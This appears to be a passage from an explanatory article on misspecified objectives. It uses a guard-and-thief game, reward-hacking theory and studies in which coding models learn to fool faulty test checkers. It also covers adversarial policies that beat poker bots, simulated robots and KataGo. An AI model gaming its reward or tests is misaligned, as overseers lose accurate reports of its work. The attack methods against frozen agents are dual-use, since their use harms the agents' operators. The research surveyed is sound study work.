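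To profit from the guard's mistake, the thief has to depart from its minimax strategy and adapt to this guard. The minimax strategy is to attack site 1 on 60 percent of nights, which earns 2.4 whatever the guard does, so a test against a thief who plays it would not reveal the mistake.

Some errors in the objective don't change the guard's policy, because the policy depends only on the ratio of the two sites' values. A guard trained on values of 8 and 12 still covers site 1 with probability 0.4. Training on 5 and 7 instead raises that probability to 0.417, so an attack on site 2 causes an expected loss of 2.5. This objective still ranks the outcomes correctly, with losing site 2 worst, losing site 1 next and losing nothing best. But an agent that has to randomise also needs the right relative payoffs, because they determine how often it should choose each action.

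### Random errors of the same size

Now suppose the errors are random. Each night the guard receives new values, either (6, 4) or (2, 8) with equal probability, and plays the minimax policy for them. Both values are off by 2 every night, as in the swapped objective. The guard covers site 1 with probability 0.6 on some nights and 0.2 on others, so the overall probability is 0.4. A thief who cannot see the draw therefore gets 2.4 on average from either site, the same as if the guard had made no errors.

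It matters here that the thief can't see the draw. A thief who could see it would attack site 2 on the (6, 4) nights for 3.6 and site 1 on the (2, 8) nights for 3.2, an average of 3.4. The draw must also change from night to night. If training fixes a single draw, as a reward model fixes the noise in its raters' choices, the guard has the same weak site every night and the thief can find it.

The exact result also depends on the two values always summing to 10. The guard's $p$ is then $a/10$, so averaging the values gives the same policy as averaging the policies. If site 2 instead stays at its correct value of 6 while site 1 is set to 2 or 6 equally often, the guard covers site 1 with probability 0.25 or 0.5, an average of 0.375. A thief who always attacks site 1 then gets an average of 2.5 a night. The owner loses 0.1 a night to these errors even though they average zero, which is far less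 than the 1.2 lost when the values are swapped.

### Predictability with the right objective

Many agents learn to do well against the opponents they meet in training. Suppose a guard can cover one of two sites each night, where site 1 is worth 4 and site 2 is worth 6, and trains against thieves who attack each site half the time. With the correct values, covering site 2 prevents an average loss of 3 and covering site 1 prevents only 2, so the guard learns to cover site 2 every night. A thief who notices this attacks site 1 and takes 4. If the guard's objective swaps the two values, the guard learns to cover site 1 every night, and the thief takes 6 from site 2.

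| How the guard was trained | Chance of covering site 1 | Loss to a random thief | Loss to a thief who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, correct values | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Minimax, values redrawn nightly | 0.4 on average | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Minimax, swapped values | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Best response, correct values | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Best response, swapped values | 1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The guard that best-responds with correct values loses more to an adapting thief than the minimax guard with the wrong objective, entirely because it is predictable. It has the lowest loss of any guard against random thieves, so a developer who tested only against them would choose it.

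The guard in the last row has both faults and loses 3.6 more than it should. Correcting its values first would reduce the loss by 2, and then teaching it to mix would reduce it by the other 1.6. In the reverse order, teaching it to mix would reduce the loss by 2.4 and correcting its values by 1.2. The two faults interact, so no single figure gives the share of the loss caused by the wrong objective.

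### How much an error can cost

If no payoff in the training objective is wrong by more than $\epsilon$, a minimax policy trained on it falls at most $2\epsilon$ below the minimax value, whatever the opponent does.

To prove this, write $L(x,y)$ for the true average loss when the guard plays policy $x$ and the thief plays $y$, and $\tilde L(x,y)$ for the loss according to the training objective. The two differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every pair of moves, so they also differ by at most $\epsilon$ on average when the players mix. Let $x^*$ be the true minimax policy, which never loses more than $v$, and let $\tilde x$ be the minimax policy for the training objective, which never loses more than $\tilde v$ by that objective. Then for any $y$,

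$$L(\tilde x, y) \;\le\; \tilde L(\tilde x, y) + \epsilon \;\le\; \tilde v + \epsilon.$$

The training process could also have chosen $x^*$. By the training objective, $x^*$ never loses more than $v+\epsilon$, and $\tilde x$ has a worst case at least as good, so $\tilde v \le v + \epsilon$. Putting the two together gives

$$L(\tilde x, y) \;\le\; v + 2\epsilon.$$

The factor of 2 arises because the training objective can overrate the policy the agent chooses and underrate the one it should have chosen. The factor cannot be smaller. For example, suppose the opponent has only one move and the agent has two options, with true losses of 0 and 2. An error of 1 in each can make them look equal, and an agent that picks the wrong one loses 2.

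For the swapped values, $\epsilon$ is 2 and the bound allows a loss of 6.4, which is uninformative because the thief can never take more than 6. The bound is more useful for small errors. If the training objective sets the value of site 1 too high by $e$ and the value of site 2 too low by the same amount, the thief's best attack earns $2.4 + 0.6e$, so a small error in the payoffs adds little to the loss.

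A policy that best-responds to past opponents has no such protection. Suppose that past thieves attacked site 1 on 59 percent of nights. With correct values, covering site 2 prevents an average loss of 2.46 and covering site 1 prevents 2.36, so the guard always covers site 2 and an adapting thief takes 4 from site 1. If the training objective values the sites at 4.2 and 5.8, covering site 1 appears better, so the guard always covers it and the thief takes 6 from site 2. An error of 0.2 in each value therefore raises the worst-case loss by 2, whereas it would raise a minimax guard's by only 0.12.

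Against the past thieves, switching loses only 0.10 a night. The proof still holds if $y$ is fixed at their behaviour, so a best response to them is within $2\epsilon$ of the best possible result *against them*. The proof does not limit the loss to anyone who behaves differently.

### Equilibria under mistaken rewards

*A Computational Characterization of Multiagent Games with Fallacious Rewards* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) proves a version of this bound for a mistaken player whose opponent plays an optimal strategy for the real game. The steps of another proof in the paper extend the bound to any opponent. This extension is needed to cover exploitation, because the guard loses nothing from its mistake against an optimal thief.

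They also show that outcomes can be much worse outside zero-sum games. In the game below, the row player chooses U or D, the column player chooses L or R, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | −10, −10 | 9, −9 |
| **D** | −9, 9 | 10, 10 |

Whatever the other does, the row player earns more from D and the column player earns more from R, so both get 10. Now suppose both players believe that D gives the row player 2 less than it really does, and that R gives the column player 2 less than it really does, whatever the other player chooses. The mistaken game has payoffs of −10, −10 and 9, −11 in the top row and −11, 9 and 8, 8 in the bottom row. U and L now look better in every case, so both players end up with −10, which is 20 less than they would have got without the error of 2.

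Both players share the mistake in this example. If only the row player made it and chose U, the column player would respond with R, leaving the row player with 9 and the column player with −9. The column player would bear most of the loss despite having made no mistake. The $2\epsilon$ bound still holds for the payoff a player can guarantee itself, but here the row player can guarantee only −9, far less than the 10 it gets when both choose well.

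A counterpart can also plant the error. Procaccia and Rosenschein consider players who announce their payoffs before the game, and give this example:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

The row player prefers D in either column, so the column player should choose L, and each gets 1. But suppose the row player falsely reports that D would give it −1. The column player then expects U and chooses R, and the row player plays D and gets 2, leaving the column player with 0. It is easy to compute whether such a lie can gain more than a given amount when there are two players, but with three or more the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

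### Poker programs that solved the wrong game

Poker provides evidence about agents that have the right objective but a wrong model of the game. In two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and the version used in the annual computer competition had more than $10^{160}$ decision points, too many for developers to solve. Their programs grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, computed a near-minimax strategy for this simplified game and translated it back into real play.

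Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much an opponent could win from such programs. An exact best response was too expensive to compute, so they devised a cheaper substitute called *local best response*. It tracks the probability that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible hands, and updates it after every action by asking how often the program would take that action with each hand. It then considers each possible bet on the assumption that nobody will bet again. If the pot is $P$, the amount needed to call is $c$, the program folds with probability $f$, and the attacker otherwise wins with probability $w$, then raising by $a$ is worth

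$$fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\big].$$

The attacker takes the most valuable action, or folds if none is worth more than zero. Because this strategy is legal, a true best response must win at least as much.

The table gives the attacker's average winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets). A player who folded every hand would lose an average of 750 per hand.

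| Program | Attacker may only fold or call | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, where less than 24 thousandths separated the top three in their matches. Slumbot beat Act1 in direct play but lost more to the attacker. Results against ordinary opponents were therefore a poor guide to exploitability, as they were for the guard tested against random thieves.

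Grouping the hands caused most of the losses. The attacker won between 2,597 and 4,040 using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, which the simplified games almost always included. Another program, which distinguished every hand but considered only those bets, lost just 90 to an exact best response limited to the same bets. When the attacker could use other bet sizes, the program lost 2,403.

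The $2\epsilon$ bound does not apply here, because its proof assumes that the wrong game contains every move the opponent can make. The real attacker could tell grouped hands apart and choose unlisted bets, which the simplified opponents could not do. Unlike most counterparts, it could also query the program for its probabilities with every hand.

These results describe older poker programs. Lisý and Bowling expected that only a substantially different approach would come close to minimax play. In 2017, DeepStack and Libratus, which recomputed their strategies during play for the situation at hand, beat professional players at this form of poker. DeepStack's developers reported that local best response failed to win against it. Such a failure is weak evidence that a program is safe, because the program that distinguished every hand also beat local best response when both used only that program's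 few bet sizes, yet an exact best response with those bets could still win 90 from it.

### When two objectives must disagree

How accurate would a training objective have to be to make optimising it safe? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict answer. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

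$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $i$. If no such pair exists, raising the training reward can never lower the true one.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A training reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe if the robot must choose a definite set of rooms, because no set scores higher than another on that reward while being worth less to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

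The safe case stops being safe once the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic on half of all days earns 0.5 on both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns 1 on the true reward and 0 on the training reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

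The proof relies on a policy's total reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless the sums for two objectives increase in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent this, because such a change is still possible within those limits.

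Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite list of policies, there is a safe reward with a different ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition: the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. The guard facing a thief with fixed habits shows why. The guard's policy is a single number $p$, and any objective that isn't constant either always rises or always falls as $p$ increases. If two such objectives rank one pair of policies differently, they must therefore rank every pair in opposite orders.

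The 2026 paper extends the theory to agents with the right reward but a wrong world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. It calls two world models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The earlier proof does not apply, because total reward is not a weighted sum of a model's transition probabilities. The paper instead compares how total reward changes under each model as the policy changes. Either some small policy change raises total reward under one model and lowers it under the other, or the two models agree on every ranking. So nearly every imperfect model is exploitable when the agent can vary its policy freely. Even limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does not guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists.

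The paper also measures how large the disagreements can be. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the predicted probability of any event after an action is wrong by at most $\delta$. Then no two policies can each look better than the other by more than $\varepsilon$ under one of the models, as long as the agent plans no further ahead than

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

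steps. (This is an effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one.) For $\varepsilon = 1$ and an error of 1 percent, the limit is 11 steps. An error of 0.01 percent raises it to 101, so planning about ten times as far ahead takes a model a hundred times as accurate.

Neither paper's theorems involve a counterpart. They hold the environment fixed, while a counterpart is a part of the environment that changes in response to the agent. In the 2026 paper, "exploitable" refers to the agent's own optimiser taking advantage of a flawed model. Both papers' theorems prove that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will find it, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

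In the guard game, that change can determine whether two objectives are hackable. If the thief attacks site 1 with frequency $q$, raising $p$ changes the true loss at a rate of $6-10q$ and the loss under the swapped values at a rate of $4-10q$. These rates have opposite signs only when $q$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Against a thief who attacks site 1 on 30 percent of nights, the swapped values rank every policy correctly and lead the guard to cover site 2 every night. The pair is unhackable in that environment, but a thief who switches to site 1 takes 4 each night.

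### Whether capability makes things worse

Optimising a wrong objective more effectively can do harm by itself. An untrained guard that chooses a site by coin toss loses 3 a night to a thief who always attacks site 2. Training the guard perfectly on the swapped values raises this loss to 3.6, whereas training it on the correct values would have lowered the loss to 2.4.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this idea, without an adversarial counterpart, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid, and trained agents with networks of different sizes on each. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, which they call a *phase transition*.

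In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true objective was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged the cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road and left them there, which kept the average speed high because the many cars on the motorway could keep moving fast. The other drivers benefited without having adapted to the agent.

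Giving the right goals the wrong weights did damage in one of four cases, while measuring a goal by the wrong quantity, or only in some places, did damage in four of five. Greater capability helped in one case, Riverraid, where the reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and also earned more of the game's points.

More recent experiments with language models have produced conflicting results on the effect of model size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a reward that checked only the form of the answer and favoured refusal. The share of answers that a larger model judged to be reward hacking fell from 42.6 percent at 2 billion parameters to 18.3 percent at 32 billion. Still, the largest model's answers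 were worse than its answers before this training in 54.9 percent of comparisons. Its hacking rate fell to 11.9 percent when the reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests of those features working together. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, and stronger models showed a smaller drop on the hidden ones. *SpecBench* treats the whole drop as reward hacking, but a model too weak to make the features work together would also show a drop, even without gaming the tests. The measured drop therefore combines the effects of a wrong objective and low capability.

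Longer training gives results closer to those of Pan and colleagues. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs, using a checker that the model could fool in three ways. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while its pass rate with the faulty checker rose to 0.86. When questioned, the model could explain how to fool the checker about 60 steps before it began to do so regularly. Switching to the complete tests cut the rate of hacking from 40 to 3 percent, but when the faulty checker was restored, regular hacking reappeared within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Correcting a reward can thus suppress the behaviour without removing the agent's ability to resume it.

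These studies used different tasks and definitions of hacking, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, declines to infer any general effect of size from comparisons between models. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. In its experiments, models returned to hacking when honest solutions earned too little reward. Making the tasks easier kept one small model honest throughout, though another still relapsed. Limiting how many correct solutions counted in each training step brought hacking back sooner in both. A more capable model finds more honest solutions as well as more hacks, so its size may matter less than whether the training objective rewards the honest solutions or the hacks more. In the motorway simulation, stopping the cars earned more reward than merging them well, so even a more skilled agent could not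 earn as much by merging.

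## How a counterpart learns to beat a fixed policy

A thief can profit from the guard with swapped values without knowing about the swap. This guard covers site 1 on 60 percent of nights, so a thief who tries both sites for a few weeks and keeps a tally of the results will settle on site 2.

### From a game to a single-player problem

The same approach works in games with many steps. Let $s$ be the current situation, $a$ the counterpart's action and $b$ the agent's action. The rules of the game give the probability $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ that the next situation is $s'$. While the agent is still learning, the counterpart faces a moving target, because the way the agent chooses $b$ keeps changing. Once the owner stops training the agent, its policy $\pi(b \mid s)$ stays the same, and averaging over it gives

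$$T_\pi(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

The left-hand side depends only on the situation and the counterpart's own action. The same averaging works for the counterpart's payoff. The counterpart therefore faces a *Markov decision process*, the standard problem of a single learner in an environment with fixed rules, and can use ordinary reinforcement learning on it. It does not know $\pi$, and so does not know $T_\pi$, but reinforcement learning needs only trial and error. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this reduction to attack game-playing agents.

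The counterpart has to play the same agent many times and find out how each game ends. More access makes the search easier. With *grey-box* access, the counterpart can query the agent's network for its action in any situation, and with *white-box* access it can read the network's weights. If the agent remembers earlier moves, its memory is part of the situation too. The problem is harder if the counterpart can't see this memory, but it is still a single-player problem.

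The formula does not include the agent's reward function. The reward function shaped $\pi$ during training, but the counterpart needs only the resulting behaviour and its own payoff. The shop's buyer can discover that complaints bring discounts without knowing about the ratings bonus.

A thief needs more nights to detect a small error in the guard's values than a large one. Each attack shows the thief where the guard was that night, and site 2 is the better target if the guard covers site 1 more than 40 percent of the time. If the thief watches the guard with swapped values for 24 nights and then goes by the observed frequency, it will pick the wrong site only about 2 percent of the time. The guard trained on values of 5 and 7 covers site 1 41.7 percent of the time, so the thief would need about 3,500 nights to reach the same confidence, for a gain of 0.1 a night.

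The reduction depends on the agent staying fixed. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is realistic because operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Freezing the model also gives a counterpart time to learn how to beat it.

### Simulated robots that fall over

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that OpenAI researchers had trained to control simulated robots in two-player contests. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shootout. In *Sumo Humans*, a player wins by staying up after the other has fallen, and *Sumo Ants* is the same contest with four-legged bodies. The agents had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps through *self-play*, which here meant playing against old versions of their opponents.

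The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many as the agent, in about eight hours on four processor cores. They received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing, and could observe the agent's actions but not its weights.

In *You Shall Not Pass*, the trained attacker won 86 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. The attacker lay on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker in the penalty shootout never stood up either. In *Sumo Humans*, falling over loses the match, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One agent fell over in 88 percent of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other agents, the kneeling attacker won only 62 and 45 percent of matches, less than the best normal opponents did.

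The researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner to test whether the attacker was confusing the runner or obstructing it. The "masked" runner always received the same typical starting position instead of the attacker's real one.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Masking the runner's view of the blocker made the runner worse against a normal blocker. But against the adversarial blocker, the runner went from usually losing to almost always winning. The adversarial blocker must therefore have been winning through what the runner saw. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever did not help.

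It takes a particular kind of unfamiliar behaviour to make these agents fail. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 percent of the time in *You Shall Not Pass* and the sumo games. In the penalty shootout they won 30 to 50 percent of the time in some cases, so unfamiliarity alone may explain part of the attackers' success there. The researchers also recorded the activity inside the agents' networks and fitted a statistical model to the patterns that a normal opponent produced. Under this model, the attackers produced the least likely patterns, though random opponents came close.

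The attack did poorly in *Sumo Ants*. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker does better when it controls more of what the agent observes. The position of a humanoid's joints is described by 24 numbers, compared with 15 for an ant's. But an ant is also harder to topple because it has four legs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the agent observes.

These agents were worse than people at the tasks, which may be why they lost. The next target was an agent far better than any person.

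### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to look ahead from the current position. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

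In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. Each attacker began with a randomly initialised network and played against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own moves. In self-play, a program that looks ahead assumes its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. Because an attacker learns little from losing every game, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

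The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A game ends when both players pass in succession. The attacker claimed one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, rated its position as winning and passed, and the attacker then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9 percent of games this way. Training it took 20.4 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, this attacker lost every game.

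They then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, at 14 percent of KataGo's training cost. It makes KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, surrounds the ring from outside, and captures it. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99 percent until shortly before it loses the ring, often until one move before. The attack also works against KataGo without the repair:

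| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching more helps it, but ten million visits take more than an hour a move even on expensive home hardware, which few users could tolerate. The attacker used 600 visits, and giving it more did not help.

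This attacker beats KataGo by reliably producing one kind of position that KataGo misjudges, but otherwise plays poorly. Human amateurs can beat it, even though KataGo beats people. Wang and colleagues treat this pattern as evidence of exploitation. An attacker that had simply become better at Go would beat people too.

Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

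People can use the weakness more effectively than the attacker did in those games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program run by someone else on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way. A counterpart can therefore learn an attack on a copy it can query freely, then use the attack against a similar agent it can only play.

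### Later attacks on Go programs

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the updated networks. One used another version of the ring and won 56 percent of its games against a May 2024 network that used 65,536 search visits per move.

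Another attacker, trained with about 6 percent of the compute used to train the network it faced, found a different weakness. It leads KataGo to give away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. The attacker won 91 percent of games this way against a December 2023 network using 512 visits, and fewer when KataGo searched longer. Tseng and colleagues find the blunder odd, because the network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, and the exchange would not have benefited KataGo even without the rule. These experiments don't show how networks from after May 2024 would fare.

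A counterpart can also find such faults without training an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations in which an agent does badly. This should suit a counterpart that can choose where an encounter starts. A Go player has to begin from an empty board, so they would still need to steer the game into the bad position.

### Whether the objective was wrong

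KataGo was correctly rewarded for winning, so when it passes too early and loses, it fails by both its training objective and its designer's goal. The shop's discounts are different because they score well on the training objective.

Some people suspected that a distorted objective was involved in KataGo's losses, because KataGo has optional settings that make it play more like a person, and a person might well pass in a game that already looks won. Wang and colleagues had switched these settings off, so KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on.

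KataGo loses these games because it misjudges certain positions, not because it is predictable. The guard has to randomise because the thief moves without seeing where the guard is. In Go, both players see the whole board and move in turn, so some perfect policy exists that never randomises. In the games that KataGo lost by passing, its forecasts of the final score were off by about 220 points. The attacker's network, which has 6 blocks of layers compared with KataGo's 40, was off by less than 2. Even a small network can judge these positions correctly if it has trained on them.

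There is still an argument that self-play itself is a misspecified objective. Write $u(\pi,\sigma)$ for the average result of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, and $D$ for the mix of opponents that self-play supplies, which are close copies of the agent. Then the training process and a designer who cares about the worst case are maximising different things:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim D}\big[u(\pi,\sigma)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma).$$

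The two versions of KataGo show how this can matter. The version with the passing repair won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits each. Against a close copy, then, the repair is a slight handicap. Against the passing attacker without search, the original loses almost every game and the repaired version wins every one. Results against copies and results against that attacker thus rank the two versions in opposite orders. (Both versions lose to the ring attack, so the strict worst case barely separates them.)

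How far this argument applies depends on what the designer wanted. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that robustness to adversaries is the key design objective in a zero-sum game such as Go. But many people use KataGo to practise and to analyse their games, and for those purposes its average strength matters more than its worst case. Its developer has tried to teach it about rings without weakening its normal play.

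Another problem for the argument is that self-play would also produce an unexploitable policy if it worked perfectly. Suppose a game treats both players alike, so that any policy scores zero on average against itself. If training ends at a policy $\pi$ that is a best response to itself, then no opponent scores more than zero against it. Zero is also the minimax value, so $\pi$ can't be exploited. The two objectives therefore agree at that end point, but real training stops somewhere else. Gleave (2020) suggests in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that this is because self-play relies on the assumption that a policy which beats stronger opponents will also beat weaker ones. The Go attacker is a counterexample, since it loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, and an agent that trains only against copies of itself may never encounter such an opponent.

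On the other reading, KataGo failed to *generalise*, or apply what it learned from familiar positions to unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues conjecture that games against the passing attacker differ greatly from anything KataGo saw in self-play. KataGo's developer suggested that the type of network might be the cause, because it could have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a strong Go program with another type of network, a vision transformer. The program lost 78 percent of games to a ring attack even with 65,536 visits. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, but say the weakness may be common to deep learning more generally.

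The two explanations are hard to separate by experiment, because adding rings to the training games changes both the opponents the agent is optimised against and the positions it generalises from. One result suggests that poor generalisation is at least part of the cause. After nine rounds of training against fresh attackers, KataGo still lost to new versions of the ring that people find no harder to handle than the old ones. If the choice of opponents were the whole problem, practice against so many rings should have helped more against the new versions.

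It seems best to call this a failure of generalisation that self-play made more likely. Any agent trains on a limited sample of situations, so if that alone made an objective misspecified, nearly every objective would be. The distinction also affects the remedy, because correcting the reward fixes the guard with swapped values, but KataGo's reward has no error to correct.

The simulated robots also failed at the contests they had trained to win. These experiments therefore show how easily a counterpart can find a weakness, but they are not direct evidence about wrong objectives. The reduction works whether or not the objective is wrong, because it uses only the agent's behaviour.

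### Attacks without direct contact

A counterpart may not need to take part in the agent's task. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders to make other agents fail. In some tests, the agents under attack fought game-controlled units in the video game StarCraft II, and the bystanders belonged to neither side. Other tests used a driving simulator. If every other party follows a fixed policy, the counterpart can average over all of them just as it does over a single agent, so the reduction still holds.

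It is hard to know what to reward when the attacker is a bystander. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's score measures the agent's loss, but a bystander has no score in the battle. Peng and colleagues also assume that the bystander can't see the agents' rewards, so they reward it for visible signs of the agents' failure, such as damage to them or delay in their task.

Bystanders also see only part of the scene, and learn how the agents fared only when the episode ends. A second network, $M$, takes what the bystanders observe at each step, $o_t$, and estimates how much that step contributed to the failure. Training adjusts $M$ to reduce

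$$\Big(R_{\text{final}} - \sum_t M(o_t)\Big)^2,$$

so that the estimates add up to the final result. The bystanders then have a reward to learn from at every step.

| Task | Agents' success without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walker against 30 small attackers | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed squads of ten | 96% | 0% |
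| Driving on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| Crossing an intersection | 72% | 28% |

During the agents' training, the neutral StarCraft units had moved at random, so the agents had no practice with bystanders that moved with a purpose. The success rates do not show whether the attack worked by confusing the agents or by getting in their way. Even a perfect driver may arrive late behind a car that blocks the lane. Gleave and colleagues limited their study to zero-sum games partly because even the best policy may be exploitable in a shared task such as driving. Hiding the bystanders from the agents, as in the masking test, would help to separate confusion from obstruction.

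The experiment also doesn't measure the attacker's gain, only the victim's loss. Peng and colleagues imagine a company that causes a rival's self-driving cars to crash. The company would profit from regularities in the cars' behavior and the rival would bear the loss, which fits the definition of exploitation.

### Exploiting without being exploited

A counterpart that adapts closely to one agent becomes vulnerable itself. In a Markov decision process with a finite number of situations and actions, at least one optimal policy never randomises, so a learner can become completely predictable. The thief who attacks site 2 every night earns 3.6 against the guard with swapped values, but earns nothing if the guard notices and moves there. The Go attacker is similarly vulnerable, since amateurs can beat it.

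*Opponent modelling* means estimating how another player behaves and choosing a response based on that estimate. The thief's tally is a simple model. Wang and colleagues propose a more elaborate one for Go, a network trained to predict KataGo's moves against the attacker. But a model can be wrong, and the opponent can change after the counterpart builds it.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) addresses this with the *restricted Nash response*, which assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability $\lambda$ and is otherwise free to choose whatever hurts the responder most. If the thief attacks site 1 with probability $q$, where $q$ is at most 0.6, the thief earns $3.6 - 2q$ from the guard with swapped values and at least $4q$ from any guard.

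| Chance of attacking site 1 | Earned from the modelled guard | Guaranteed against any guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (minimax) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.45 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 0 (best response) | 3.6 | 0 |

The restricted Nash response maximises

$$\lambda(3.6 - 2q) + (1-\lambda)\,4q.$$

This expression rises with $q$ when $\lambda$ is below two-thirds and falls when $\lambda$ is above two-thirds. A thief who is less than two-thirds sure of the model should therefore play the minimax strategy, and one who is surer should attack site 2 every night. Each extra 0.1 that the thief gains against the modelled guard lowers the guarantee by 0.2. The trade-off is better in poker, where Johanson and colleagues found that a counterpart could become much harder to exploit by giving up a small part of its winnings.

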